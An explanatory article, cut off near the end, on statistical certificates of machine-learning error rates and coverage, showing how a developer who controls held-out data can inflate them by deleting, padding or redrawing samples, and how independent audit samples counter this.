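# Who supplies the held-out data for a statistical certificate: the prover or the verifier

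## Statistical certificates and the data behind them

A statistical certificate is a claim about how often a machine-learning model errs, published with a confidence level and the supporting data and arithmetic. A typical claim is "This model errs on at most 1% of cases, with 95% confidence." To produce one, someone runs the model on a held-out set (labelled examples not used in its training), counts the errors and puts the count into a formula. The standard formula for error counts dates from 1934, and anyone who has the count can redo the calculation. Whether the result means anything depends on where the held-out examples came from.

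The prover, usually the model's developer, makes the claim and gains if others believe it. The verifier, such as an auditor, regulator or customer, checks the claim and does not trust the prover. The terms come from cryptography but also suit statistics. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) presents a bound on a classifier's error as a game in which a "Learner" tries to convince a "Verifier" that learning has taken place.

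Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. An auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate, but the company wants to keep the model secret. Suppose the company (the prover) tells the auditor (the verifier) that the model decides at most 1% of claims wrongly. The company must also specify a population, meaning all the cases the certificate covers, such as every claim it receives in a year.

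### The binomial certificate

Let $p$ be the share of the population on which the model errs. Nobody knows $p$. If someone draws $n$ claims at random, independently of one another, each of them is a coin toss that comes up "error" with probability $p$, and the chance of seeing no error at all is $(1-p)^n$. A clean run is therefore evidence against large values of $p$. The certificate reports the value at which a clean run would still have had a 5% chance:

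$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 299$ this gives 0.997%, and for $n = 298$ it gives 1.0002%, so 299 is the smallest number of clean cases that certifies a 1% error rate at 95% confidence. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) gives the general minimum as $\log \delta / \log(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the error rate to certify and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong (here 0.05). At 95% confidence, $3/n$ is close enough to the bound for a quick check.

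Plenty of good models will not get through 299 cases clean. One with a true error rate of 0.5%, well inside the claim, manages it only about 22% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson bound covers the case of $k$ failures. It is the largest $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would still have had probability $\delta$:

$$\bar{p} = \max\Big\{\, p : \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} \ge \delta \Big\}.$$

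Software usually computes the bound as the $1-\delta$ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. One failure in 299 cases raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%. To certify 1%, the company needs 473 cases if one of them fails, and 628 if two do. Langford warns against the common shortcut of taking the observed error rate plus or minus two standard deviations. After a run with no failures, that interval has zero width, which would imply that the true error rate is exactly zero.

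*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that the bound works, for language models that grade answers. The bound can fall below the true rate only if the failure count is so low that, at the true rate, the probability of a count that low or lower is less than $\delta$. Such counts occur with probability at most $\delta$, so the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The 95% confidence level describes the procedure across all the samples it might have drawn, not the share of published certificates that are true. A model with a true error rate of 2% passes 299 cases without an error about once in 420 attempts, and every certificate that puts its error rate at or below 1% is false. More generally, Balaji shows that if a procedure valid at confidence $1-\delta$ issues a certificate with probability $P$, the chance that an issued certificate is false can be as high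 as $\delta/P$. In Balaji's simulations, the standard certificate was wrong in at most 0.3% of all draws, but in up to 69% of the draws in which the procedure issued one.

Certifying a very low error rate takes many samples. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies Clopper–Pearson intervals to the rate at which a language model produces harmful text, and notes that the lower limit is trivially zero when no sample is harmful. A verifier cares more about the upper limit, which shrinks only as $3/n$ for $n$ clean samples, so certifying a rate of one in a million takes about three million of them.

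### The conformal certificate

Conformal prediction makes a different promise. The model may answer with a set of decisions instead of a single one, and the certificate states how often that set contains the right decision. That share is the coverage. Suppose the insurer's model chooses among paying in full, paying in part and refusing. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction, which uses one part of the data to train the model and another part, the calibration set, to compute a threshold:

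1. Fix the trained model, and choose a score that is high when an answer fits a case badly. For a classifier, one minus the model's estimated probability for the answer will do.
2. For each of the $n$ calibration cases, compute the score of the correct answer.
3. Sort the $n$ scores and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold, where $1-\alpha$ is the coverage to promise.
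4. For a new case, output every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 299 calibration claims and a target of 99%, the threshold is the 297th smallest score. If this score is 0.90, the set includes every decision to which the model gives a probability of at least 10%. For a claim with probabilities of 80% for full payment, 15% for part payment and 5% for refusal, the set contains full payment and part payment. A poor model produces a high threshold and large, unhelpful sets, but the coverage still holds. With fewer than 99 calibration claims, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, and the method has to output every possible decision.

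If $X_{n+1}$ is the new case, $Y_{n+1}$ its correct answer and $C(X_{n+1})$ the set, the guarantee reads

$$\Pr\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the standard proof, which ranks the new claim's score among the 299 calibration scores. If nothing distinguishes the new claim from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 300 places. The set contains the correct answer when the score falls in one of the first 297 places, which happens with probability 297/300, or 99%.

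The calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable if reordering them in any way leaves their joint probability unchanged. Informally, nothing distinguishes the new case from the others. Angelopoulos and colleagues name two ordinary situations in which this holds: independent draws from a single distribution, and random draws without replacement from a finite list, such as an insurer's file of last year's claims. The proof requires no assumptions about the model or the shape of the data.

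As Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, the guaranteed probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases, whereas a verifier holds one calibration set and wants to know about that one. Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction*, shows that split conformal methods come near the desired coverage with high probability given the calibration data in hand. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent draws and scores without ties, coverage follows a Beta distribution, with parameters 297 and 3 in the insurer's case. This gives 95% confidence that the sets miss the right decision at most 2.1% of the time, about double the nominal 1%.

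If the company wants to promise 1% at 95% confidence, it must use the largest of the 299 scores as its threshold. The calculation is then the same as the one for 299 clean cases, so the two certificates are more similar than they look. This stronger promise also needs independent draws because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, the quantiles of the calibration scores need not converge to the true quantiles if the draws are only exchangeable.

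### What a verifier can recheck

An auditor with the certificate and the data file can repeat all of the arithmetic: count the errors, solve for $p$, sort the scores, and read off the 297th. An auditor with access to the model can also rerun it on every case. The insurer wants to keep its model secret, but an auditor can still check the model's outputs using cryptography.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called its hash or digest. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same digest. A commitment is a published value that fixes a file without revealing it. Luck and colleagues require that the value leak nothing about the contents (hiding) and that the publisher be unable to pass off different contents as the original later (binding). A commitment can cover a whole dataset. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer takes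 a digest of each example and commits to all the digests together.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. *ZKBoost* (2026), a protocol for proving that someone trained a decision-tree model correctly, lists the three usual requirements. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier. Soundness means that a prover who convinces the verifier must hold secret data that make the statement true. Zero knowledge means that the exchange reveals nothing beyond that fact.

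With these tools the insurer can commit to its model and then prove what that model decided on each claim. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) defines the verifier's check as confirming that the committed model's output on a given query is $y$. One proof can also cover a whole test set, showing the auditor that the hidden model meets a given accuracy on those 299 claims. Luck and colleagues add that the same commitment protects customers afterwards, since the company can attach to each decision a proof that the certified model made it.

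A commitment to a file of 299 claims shows that the file has not changed since the commitment, but not how the claims got into it. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for training data. Its prover and verifier distrust each other, and its claims hold relative to a committed dataset, whose authenticity has to come from external authentication, trusted sources or further proofs. The same applies to held-out data. Langford calls independent draws the "only unverifiable assumption" in the theory and adds that every result depends on it. The auditor cannot tell a random sample from a curated one using the certificate alone, and curated data void the guarantee even if every calculation is right.

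### The choices behind a held-out set

Before either formula has any input, somebody has to settle the population, the draw, the labels and the reporting.

"All claims" may or may not include the claims that staff decided by hand, those from a new line of business, or next year's. The 1% is an average over whichever claims the company chose to include. If floods account for 5% of them, the model can get one flood claim in five wrong and still meet the figure, provided it makes no other mistakes. The choice of population can also change what the number measures. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies guardrails, filters meant to catch malicious prompts, and computes the Clopper–Pearson bound on malicious examples alone. The bound therefore applies to the share of attacks that slip through, and $n$ counts only the attacks in the sample, not the harmless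 prompts.

Whoever draws the sample needs a complete list of the population and a source of randomness. The guardrail paper's first assumption is that the malicious and benign examples are independent samples from their respective distributions. Independence can fail by accident. Langford gives the example of weather prediction, where the assumption is reasonable only for well-separated days. Insurance claims cluster in the same way, so 299 claims from one hailstorm hold far less information than 299 from across the year. Langford's bound also requires the learner to commit to a classifier before learning anything about the test examples.

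An error is a decision that disagrees with the label, so someone must also determine the right decision on each claim. That could be a senior claims handler, a panel or a court, and they will not always agree. Balaji used 167 to 395 problems per model, the scale of a hand-graded set, because each label takes an expert's time in the tasks that motivated the study. The insurer's 299 claims fall within that range. Relabelling one disputed claim from "correct" to "error" raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%.

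Finally, the company decides what to publish. A certificate shows one model, one held-out set and one count. The company may have tested other versions of the model, drawn other samples, or kept adding cases until it got the bound it wanted. The binomial formula assumes that the company fixed $n$ in advance and ran the test once, and the auditor cannot confirm either from the published numbers.

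## How the bounds fail when the party making the claim picks the data

Suppose the insurer wants to certify an error rate of 1%, but its model decides 5% of claims wrongly, and the insurer controls the file of held-out cases. The possible gap between the certified rate and the true one depends on whether the insurer deleted cases, planted them, or kept drawing samples until one gave a low enough error rate.

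### Deleting hard cases

To certify an error rate of at most 1%, the company needs 299 cases without an error. Its model gets 95% of claims right, so it needs about 315 random claims (299/0.95) to find 299 correct decisions. The company labels 315 claims, removes the 16 that the model got wrong and publishes the rest. The Clopper–Pearson bound is 1.0% on the published file, but would have been 7.6% on all 315 claims.

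The coin-toss model behind the bound no longer applies because no error could have stayed in this file, so a clean run gives no information about $p$. Deletion also still takes little work as the model gets worse. The prover needs 374 claims and 75 deletions if the model has a 20% error rate, and 598 claims and 299 deletions if it is wrong half the time.

In a conformal certificate, deletion lowers the threshold. The company removes the hardest fraction $\gamma$ of its calibration cases, meaning those with the highest scores. The $1-\alpha$ quantile of the remaining scores sits at the $(1-\alpha)(1-\gamma)$ quantile of the full set, so

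$$\text{coverage} \approx (1-\alpha)(1-\gamma).$$

With $\alpha = \gamma = 0.1$, the claimed 90% coverage becomes 81%. Counting ranks gives the same answer. The company deletes the 100 hardest of 1,000 calibration cases, and the procedure takes the 811th smallest score of the 900 that remain. That score was also the 811th smallest of the original 1,000, because every deleted score was higher. A new claim's score is equally likely to take any of 1,001 places among the original scores, so the set contains the right answer with probability 811/1,001, or 81.0%. Deletion breaks exchangeability because new claims can still be as hard as the ones removed from the published calibration set.

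If the prover deletes the hardest fraction $\gamma$ of the held-out data, the miss rate rises from $\alpha$ to $\alpha + \gamma - \alpha\gamma$. The relative increase is larger for stricter certificates. Deleting the hardest 10% raises the miss rate of a 90% certificate from 10% to 19%, and that of a 99% certificate from 1% to 10.9%, about eleven times the promised rate.

The company can make the bound fail without looking at individual scores, by leaving out a whole class of difficult claims. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested what happens when calibration data lack some groups. Their detectors either classify an input or abstain, and a Clopper–Pearson calculation sets the cut-off so that the error rate among accepted inputs stays within a chosen limit, with 90% confidence. On synthetic data with six groups of unequal difficulty and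 a 10% limit, none of 100 runs with random splits exceeded the limit. When Zhou and Wang calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, 27 runs exceeded it.

On images from seven AI generators, with a 20% budget, the result depended almost entirely on which generators were missing from the calibration data. No run exceeded the budget when the calibration data lacked at most one of the three hardest generators. When it lacked two of them, 21% of runs exceeded the budget, and when it lacked all three, every run did. Zhou and Wang did not pick the groups to mislead anyone, but a company that knows where its model does badly could leave those cases out of its calibration data.

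### Planting easy cases

The company can also add claims that the model is sure to get right, such as windscreen repairs with a fixed price. Let these planted cases make up a fraction $\gamma$ of the calibration set, all with scores below the threshold $t$, and let $F(t)$ be the share of the real population with scores at or below $t$. The procedure picks $t$ so that a share $1-\alpha$ of the padded set lies at or below it:

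$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)F(t) = 1-\alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F(t) = \frac{1-\alpha-\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

With 900 genuine and 100 planted cases, the threshold is the 901st smallest score overall, which is the 801st smallest genuine one, and coverage is 801/901, or 88.9%. Deleting 10% of the cases lowered coverage by nine points, while padding at the same rate lowers it by about one. The company would have to plant 47% of the set to bring coverage down to 81% by padding alone. The cases in the padded set remain exchangeable among themselves, but a new claim comes from a different distribution.

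Padding raises the miss rate from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that the miss rate also cannot exceed this value when each calibration case independently has probability $\gamma$ of coming from another distribution, whatever that distribution is. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) finds that the lowest threshold such contamination can produce in a large sample is at the same quantile, $(1-\alpha-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$.

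Planting hard cases has the opposite effect. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the foreign cases tend to have higher scores than the genuine ones, coverage never falls below the promised level and the prediction sets only get larger. The paper gives no such guarantee when the foreign scores are low. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which corrupted labels produced high scores. As the corrupted share rose from 10% to 30%, coverage of a nominal 90% interval rose from 97% to 100%, and the average interval widened from 2.7 to 7.9 units. Careless label errors may well make a certificate understate coverage in this way. A prover gains nothing from wider intervals, so one who pads the data deliberately will add easy cases, which make the certificate overstate coverage.

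In a binomial certificate, the prover can lower the measured error rate by padding the data with claims the model is sure to get right. With 286 such claims and 13 genuine ones, a model with a 5% error rate on genuine claims gets all 299 right about half the time, since $0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$.

Swapping hard cases for easy ones combines deletion and padding. If the company replaces the 100 hardest of 1,000 calibration cases with easy ones, the threshold drops by 100 ranks and coverage falls to 801/1,001, or 80.0%. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) analyses an adversary who alters at most $k$ calibration cases, and constructs larger sets that keep the promised coverage, provided the verifier can bound $k$.

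### Drawing again until a sample comes out well

A company can leave every case untouched and still choose among whole samples. Take a model whose error rate is a hair above 1%. One random sample of 299 yields a false certificate with probability $\delta = 0.05$. If the company draws $m$ independent samples and publishes the best, the probability is

$$1-(1-\delta)^m,$$

which is 64% for $m = 20$. Every one of the 20 samples satisfies the assumption of independent draws. The published one does not, because the company picked it for its result.

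Redrawing is much less effective than deletion when the model is clearly too inaccurate. At a true error rate of 3%, a sample of 299 contains no errors with probability $0.97^{299}$, or about once in 9,000 draws. At 5%, it takes about 4.6 million draws, where deletion took 16 removals. But draws can be very quick. A company with 10,000 labelled claims, 300 of them wrongly decided, can have a computer pick random subsets of 299 until one contains no errors. That takes about 10,400 attempts on average, which a computer can do in seconds. Secretly repeating a random draw is called grinding, and public randomness exists largely to prevent it.

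A milder version is to add cases to a disappointing sample. The company tests 299 claims and, if it finds any errors, extends the sample to 473, where one error is still few enough to certify an error rate of at most 1%, and then to 628, where two are. These extensions raise the chance of a false certificate for a model just over the limit from 5.0% to 9.3%, and the chance keeps rising towards certainty as the company allows itself more of them.

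The standard repair divides $\delta$ by the number of attempts. A clean sample must then have

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

cases, where $\alpha$ is the error rate to certify. For a 1% claim at 95% confidence, that means 597 cases if $m = 20$ and 1,205 if $m = 9{,}000$. Each doubling of $m$ adds only about 69 cases.

The same correction applies when a procedure tries several thresholds on one sample. Balaji tries up to 20 thresholds to certify language-model answers at a 10% error rate and 90% confidence, which raises the minimum error-free sample from 22 to 51. Testing every threshold at the full $\delta$, with a starting point chosen from the data, raised the average share of answers accepted from 21% to 43%, but Balaji notes this version has no proof of validity.

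Zhou and Wang tuned a cut-off until the error rate on 200 calibration cases was within a 5% budget, without a confidence bound or a correction for the search. The real error rate exceeded the budget in 49% to 73% of synthetic trials. With corrected Clopper–Pearson bounds, it never exceeded the budget, but the method accepted almost nothing at that budget. The missing confidence bound accounts for part of the difference, so the figures do not isolate the effect of searching.

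The correction loosens the bound only slightly, but it requires $m$, the number of samples the company drew, which only the company knows. If the verifier divides the allowed failure probability by 20 when the company made 9,000 attempts, the certificate has no valid confidence level. The same problem arises when developers test many models on one benchmark.

### Choosing among calibration sets

Conformal certificates need a separate calculation for redrawing the calibration set, because they have no pass or fail result. Every calibration set yields a threshold, and some thresholds are too low. A company has a reason to prefer a low threshold because it gives smaller prediction sets, which look more useful, while the certificate still states 90% coverage.

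How much lower depends on the spread of the Beta distribution that coverage follows. The distribution arises because replacing each score by its population quantile turns the calibration set into $n$ uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Coverage is the $k$-th smallest of them, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ is the rank of the threshold:

$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\, n+1-k), \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{k(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}}.$$

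For a 90% target and $n = 100$, coverage follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution, with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. Nine calibration sets in ten give coverage between 84.8% and 94.5%. For $n = 1{,}000$, the distribution is Beta(901, 100), the standard deviation is 0.95 points, and the range is 88.4% to 91.5%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the lower tail of the distribution gives the frequency of bad calibration sets.

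A verifier who trusts how the data were drawn can use the distribution of coverage to choose a sample size. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does this with the inverse Beta function. For a nominal coverage of 90%, the verifier needs about 2,500 cases to ensure, with 95% confidence, that actual coverage is at least 89%.

The table compares the true coverage behind a claimed 90%. In the rows for repeated draws, the company draws a new calibration set from the population each time and keeps the one with the lowest coverage. The figure in those rows is the median result.

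| What the company does | $n = 100$ | $n = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Draws once (mean coverage) | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| Keeps the lowest of 20 draws | 84.1% | 88.2% |
| Keeps the lowest of 1,000 draws | 78.4% | 86.7% |
| Plants 10% easy cases | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| Deletes the hardest 10% | 81.2% | 81.0% |
| Deletes the hardest half | 45.5% | 45.1% |

With 1,000 cases, even a thousand redraws lower coverage by little more than three percentage points. The company would need hundreds of trillions of draws to reach the 81% that it gets by deleting 100 cases. Chance affects coverage more when the calibration set is small, so a verifier should worry about redrawing when $n$ is 100. Deletion, by contrast, can drive coverage towards zero at either size as $\gamma$ approaches one.

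Deleting cases is, in a sense, also a way of choosing the best of many samples. There are about $6 \times 10^{139}$ ways to keep 900 cases out of 1,000, and the company picks the most favourable one. No one could draw that many random samples, but the company can quickly find the best subset by sorting the cases by score.

Redrawing the data can also inflate measured coverage. Companies often check coverage on a separate test set, which adds more sampling noise. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that coverage measured this way follows a Beta-binomial distribution. With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test cases, its standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points. If a method's true average coverage is 90%, the best of 20 such trials typically shows about 92%.

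### What filtering does to contaminated data

Analysts often have honest reasons for removing cases from a calibration set. An analyst who suspects that some cases are corrupt may compute an anomaly score for each and discard the most unusual. Wang studies this practice, called trimming, when some calibration cases come from a foreign distribution but all new cases come from the genuine one. In Wang's analysis, trimming produces the distribution of the cases that pass the filter, not the genuine distribution. Some foreign cases may remain, and some genuine ones may be missing.

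Wang derives an exact formula for coverage after trimming. The threshold is a random quantile of the retained scores, and the quantile level follows the Beta distribution above. Coverage is the average share of *genuine* scores at or below that threshold. When there is no contamination and the filter removes the highest scores, the formula reduces to the deletion formula.

One of Wang's experiments comes close to deliberate padding. Foreign cases made up 20% of the 320 calibration cases. They had unusual inputs and lay almost exactly on the model's predicted line, so their scores were very low. Without trimming, a nominal 90% interval covered 87.1% of genuine cases over 100 repetitions, close to the 87.5% given by the padding formula.

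Trimming removed nearly all the foreign cases, but coverage was lower when it also removed more of the genuine ones. Coverage was 88.6% with a filter that discarded about 5% of the genuine cases and 89.5% with one that discarded 1%, compared with 89.8% for a calibration set with no foreign cases. Genuine cases with unusual inputs were noisier in this experiment, so the stricter filter deleted more of the hard cases. An analyst acting in good faith can therefore reduce coverage in the same way as a company that deletes its failures, though by less.

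In another experiment, the filter did not separate the two kinds of case. It kept about 94% of each, and coverage stayed at 87.5%. A prover who plants easy cases that resemble ordinary ones would create the same situation.

Foreign data do no harm if their scores are distributed like the genuine ones. Clarkson and colleagues show that the loss of coverage is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap between the two cumulative score distributions. Wang tested this with American census records, predicting employment for Californians after mixing people from Texas, New York and Florida into the calibration data. Coverage was 89.9% even when 30% of the calibration cases came from other states. Accidentally mixing similar populations may therefore barely reduce coverage, but this offers little reassurance when the prover selects the foreign cases for their scores.

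Wang's analysis has a limit that matters here. The foreign distribution can be anything, but nobody chooses it after seeing the calibration sample. A prover who looks at the scores first can do more damage, as the swap of 100 cases did. Wang does give one result for choices made after seeing the data. If the analyst selects one of $K$ filters from a list fixed in advance, a guarantee survives with a deduction of

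$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\beta)}{2N}}$$

from coverage, where $N$ is the number of retained cases and $\beta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. For $N = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the deduction is 4.3 points for a single filter and 5.8 points for 20. The same calculation over every way of keeping 900 cases out of 1,000 gives a deduction of about 42 points, which leaves nothing worth certifying. The guarantee also requires independent knowledge of how far each filter shifts the scores.

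If contamination can take any form, Wang notes, the contaminated sample alone cannot in general reveal the coverage on genuine cases, because the same file is compatible with many different populations. The remedy is a fresh audit sample:

1. Fix the rule that produces the prediction sets, however the company arrived at it.
2. Draw new labelled cases at random from the population, independently of everything that went into the rule.
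3. Count how many of the sets contain the right answer.
4. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on coverage from that count.

The bound holds whether the company trimmed, padded, deleted or tried 9,000 versions, because none of that affects the new cases. A small audit can also expose a large overstatement. If deletion has reduced a claimed 90% coverage to 81%, an audit of 100 claims will typically find about 81 covered. If the true coverage were 90%, a count of 81 or lower would occur only about 0.5% of the time. With 1,000 audit claims and 810 covered, the verifier can certify at least 78.8% coverage at 95% confidence. The bound depends on the independence in step 2, so it would no longer be guaranteed if the company selected the audit sample.

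### Why a larger sample does not help

Asking for a larger sample makes it harder, but not impossible, for the company to redraw until its model passes. If the company must show at most two errors in 628 cases instead of none in 299, a model with a 3% error rate passes about once in a million draws instead of once in 9,000.

Adding more cases does not correct the error caused by deletion or padding. Zhang and colleagues split the error in a conformal threshold into a sampling part, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a contamination part, which does not depend on $n$. Wang's largest experiment shows the same split. With a filter that discarded about 5% of genuine cases, coverage was 88.8% with 320 calibration cases and 88.9% with 10,000, against a target of 90%. Over the same range, Wang's cautious lower bound on coverage, computed with independent audit data, rose from 71% to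 85% because the estimate became more precise.

In the binomial case, a larger file can make the certificate less accurate, because the certified error rate falls while the true rate stays the same. If the insurer labels 3,153 claims and deletes the 158 that its model got wrong, the remaining 2,995 support a certified rate of 0.1%. The model still gets 5% of claims wrong, so the certified rate is too low by a factor of 50 instead of five.

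## Experiments that compare chosen test data with fresh data

The insurer is an invented example, but researchers have run experiments on similar situations. In each, someone chooses the test data or predicts what it will be, and a second sample or a fuller collection then shows what the original test data hid. Most of these experiments measure accuracy, fairness or rank, not a certified bound.

### Disclosing part of a file

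*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) studies a lender that wants to look fair. The lender (the prover) publishes some of its past decisions, and a verifier checks whether two groups of applicants get loans at the same rate. In the main experiment, incomes were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender approved applicants with incomes above 0.5 in one group and above 0.3 in the other, so the true approval rates were 50% and 70%, a fairness gap of 0.2.

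The lender had 1,000 records and chose 200 of them to disclose. On those 200, the gap fell below 0.1. The verifier had a separate random sample of 200 applicants but did not know how the lender had decided their applications. The verifier did know that income was the only feature that mattered, which a real auditor could not count on knowing.

The verifier compared incomes in the two samples, first for everyone and then for each group, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. The test was set to reject 5% of honest samples. Over 100 repetitions, it rejected the chosen subset about 5% of the time, which is no more often than it would reject an honest sample.

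That result held at only one setting, where the disclosed file showed an approval rate of about 60% for both groups, halfway between the true rates. It also depended partly on the small samples. With about 100 applicants per group on each side, the test detects a difference only when the two distributions differ by roughly 0.19 at some income, and the lender needs a shift of only 0.1 to show 60% instead of 50% or 70%. With 1,000 applicants per group on each side, the threshold would be about 0.06, and the verifier would usually catch the lender.

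In a second version, a higher income raised the chance of approval but did not determine it. Income was then a much weaker predictor of decisions, so a file could have the right mix of incomes but the wrong mix of decisions. The tests seldom rejected the disclosed file at any approval rate between 25% and 95%, and more data would not have helped.

Fukuchi and colleagues repeated the exercise on two sets of real records. The first set came from a Florida sheriff's office and concerned COMPAS, a software score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The verifier held the records of 1,278 randomly chosen defendants, and the prover disclosed 2,000 of the other 4,000 records. The second set was the Adult dataset, in which 30% of men and 10% of women have a high income. Fukuchi and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 records. The prover disclosed 2,000 of 20,000 test records, and the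 verifier held another 18,842.

Selection reduced the visible gap in both cases. This time the verifier measured the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one sample's points would have to move to match the other's. At the most favourable setting, the chosen COMPAS subset was as close to the verifier's records as a random subset was. Fukuchi and colleagues used a distance because they found the usual two-sample tests too weak when comparing many features at once. The experiments therefore show that the available tests miss this kind of selection, but they don't rule out a test that could detect it.

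### What a better-equipped checker can find

Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, give the checking side access to more data. The company submits a sample to an auditor, who sees nothing else, but a supervisory authority can demand the full dataset and test whether the sample represents it. The auditor computes the disparate impact ratio, the lower group's approval rate divided by the higher group's. Many rules require a ratio of at least 0.8, so Fukuchi's lender, at 50/70 or 0.71, would fail.

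The study covers seven datasets, with samples of 10%, and treats a sample as manipulated if it fails any of four tests of distributional similarity. Some manipulated samples pass all four. An authority that holds the full dataset can avoid the problem by computing the ratio on all of it. The tests remain useful for deciding whether the company submitted an unrepresentative sample, for which it is liable in this framework.

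Larger audits can make unfairness harder to conceal, but they don't always expose all of it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) measures how much unfairness a platform can conceal while its detection score stays below the auditor's threshold, for audit budgets from 100 to 5,000. For a classifier that detects smiles in photographs, the concealable amount shrank towards zero as the budget grew. In many other cases, some unfairness remained undetectable even at high budgets.

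The insurer's file is even harder to catch with a general test. Deleting 16 of 315 claims removes about 5% of the data, so no feature's cumulative distribution can shift by more than about 0.05. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of the remaining 299 claims against the whole population detects only differences of about 0.08 or more.

An auditor who knows the business could do better by counting the claims of each kind. If floods make up 5% of claims and the company has deleted all of them, the auditor will notice, because a random sample of 299 claims would include no floods only about once in 4.6 million samples. But if the model's mistakes are scattered evenly over every kind of claim, deleting them doesn't change the distribution of any feature, so counting won't reveal the deletion.

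### Audit data known in advance

A prover can also fit the model to the test data without changing them. Luck and colleagues tested this case on six tabular datasets covering employment, income, reoffending, credit and crime. From each dataset they set aside 30% as fresh data and drew an audit set of 1,000 records, or 500 for the smallest dataset. The prover saw the audit set before fixing the model and controlled all the training data. In the schemes they attacked, the auditor sees only a zero-knowledge proof of the model's performance on the audit set.

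Luck and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs. In the most extreme case, a model was over 99% accurate on the audit set and under 30% accurate on fresh records from the same distribution. Ten errors in 1,000 audit cases would give a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 1.7% on the error rate, but the model's error rate on fresh records was above 70%.

An accuracy below 30% on a yes-or-no question is worse than chance, and reversing the model's answers would make them right more than 70% of the time. No developer gets such a model by accident. The figure shows how little a known audit set constrains a prover who means to cheat, but it doesn't measure how far off a typical developer's score is.

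In another run, on employment records, the prover aimed for as many refusals as possible, which is closer to what a dishonest insurer might want. The refusal rate approached 100% on fresh data but stayed near its honest level on the audit set. Accuracy rose towards 100% on the audit set and fell to about 60% outside it. In the fairness experiments on three datasets, the gap between groups was close to 0 in the audit and close to 1 on fresh data.

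Most of these models were decision trees, which sort cases through yes-or-no splits. A tree can keep splitting until it isolates individual training cases, so it memorises easily, and Luck and colleagues can prove that their attack works on such trees. Boosted trees, which combine hundreds of small trees, also passed the audit on three datasets, over five runs.

The evidence on neural networks is preliminary. Over ten runs on employment records, networks averaged 88.8% accuracy on the audit data and 69.8% on held-out data. This gap is much smaller than for trees, but an audit on 1,000 cases would still falsely certify an error rate of at most about 13%, when the true rate is 30%. Luck and colleagues leave open how the effect depends on a network's capacity.

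They also checked whether an auditor could detect the attack by comparing the training data with the audit data one feature at a time, using Welch's t-test for means and Levene's test for variances. Each test would flag about 5% of honest datasets by chance, but neither test flagged any of the manipulated ones. The manipulated data matched the audit data more closely than honest data did. For age in one of the two classes, the average Welch statistic was 0.003 for manipulated data and 0.65 for honest data.

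An auditor might treat such a close match as a warning sign. Luck and colleagues reply that the prover can make the match less close, at a somewhat higher risk of failing the audit. No test of the audit set itself would find anything wrong, because the set was a random sample and the prover's only advantage came from seeing it too early.

### Choosing which datasets to report

Researchers who propose a new method usually choose the handful of public datasets they test it on. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a widely used collection, shows how this choice can mislead by testing a deliberately bad idea, throwing away the first quarter of every time series before comparing them. This beat the standard method on all 20 datasets picked for the purpose but did poorly on the full archive. The paper adds that an outsider can hardly ever tell whether someone chose a subset before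 or after computing the results.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets can affect the ranking of forecasting methods. They ran 13 methods, seven classical and six based on deep learning, on 13 benchmark datasets by their count (their table lists 14). They ranked the methods by forecast error on every subset of datasets of a given size.

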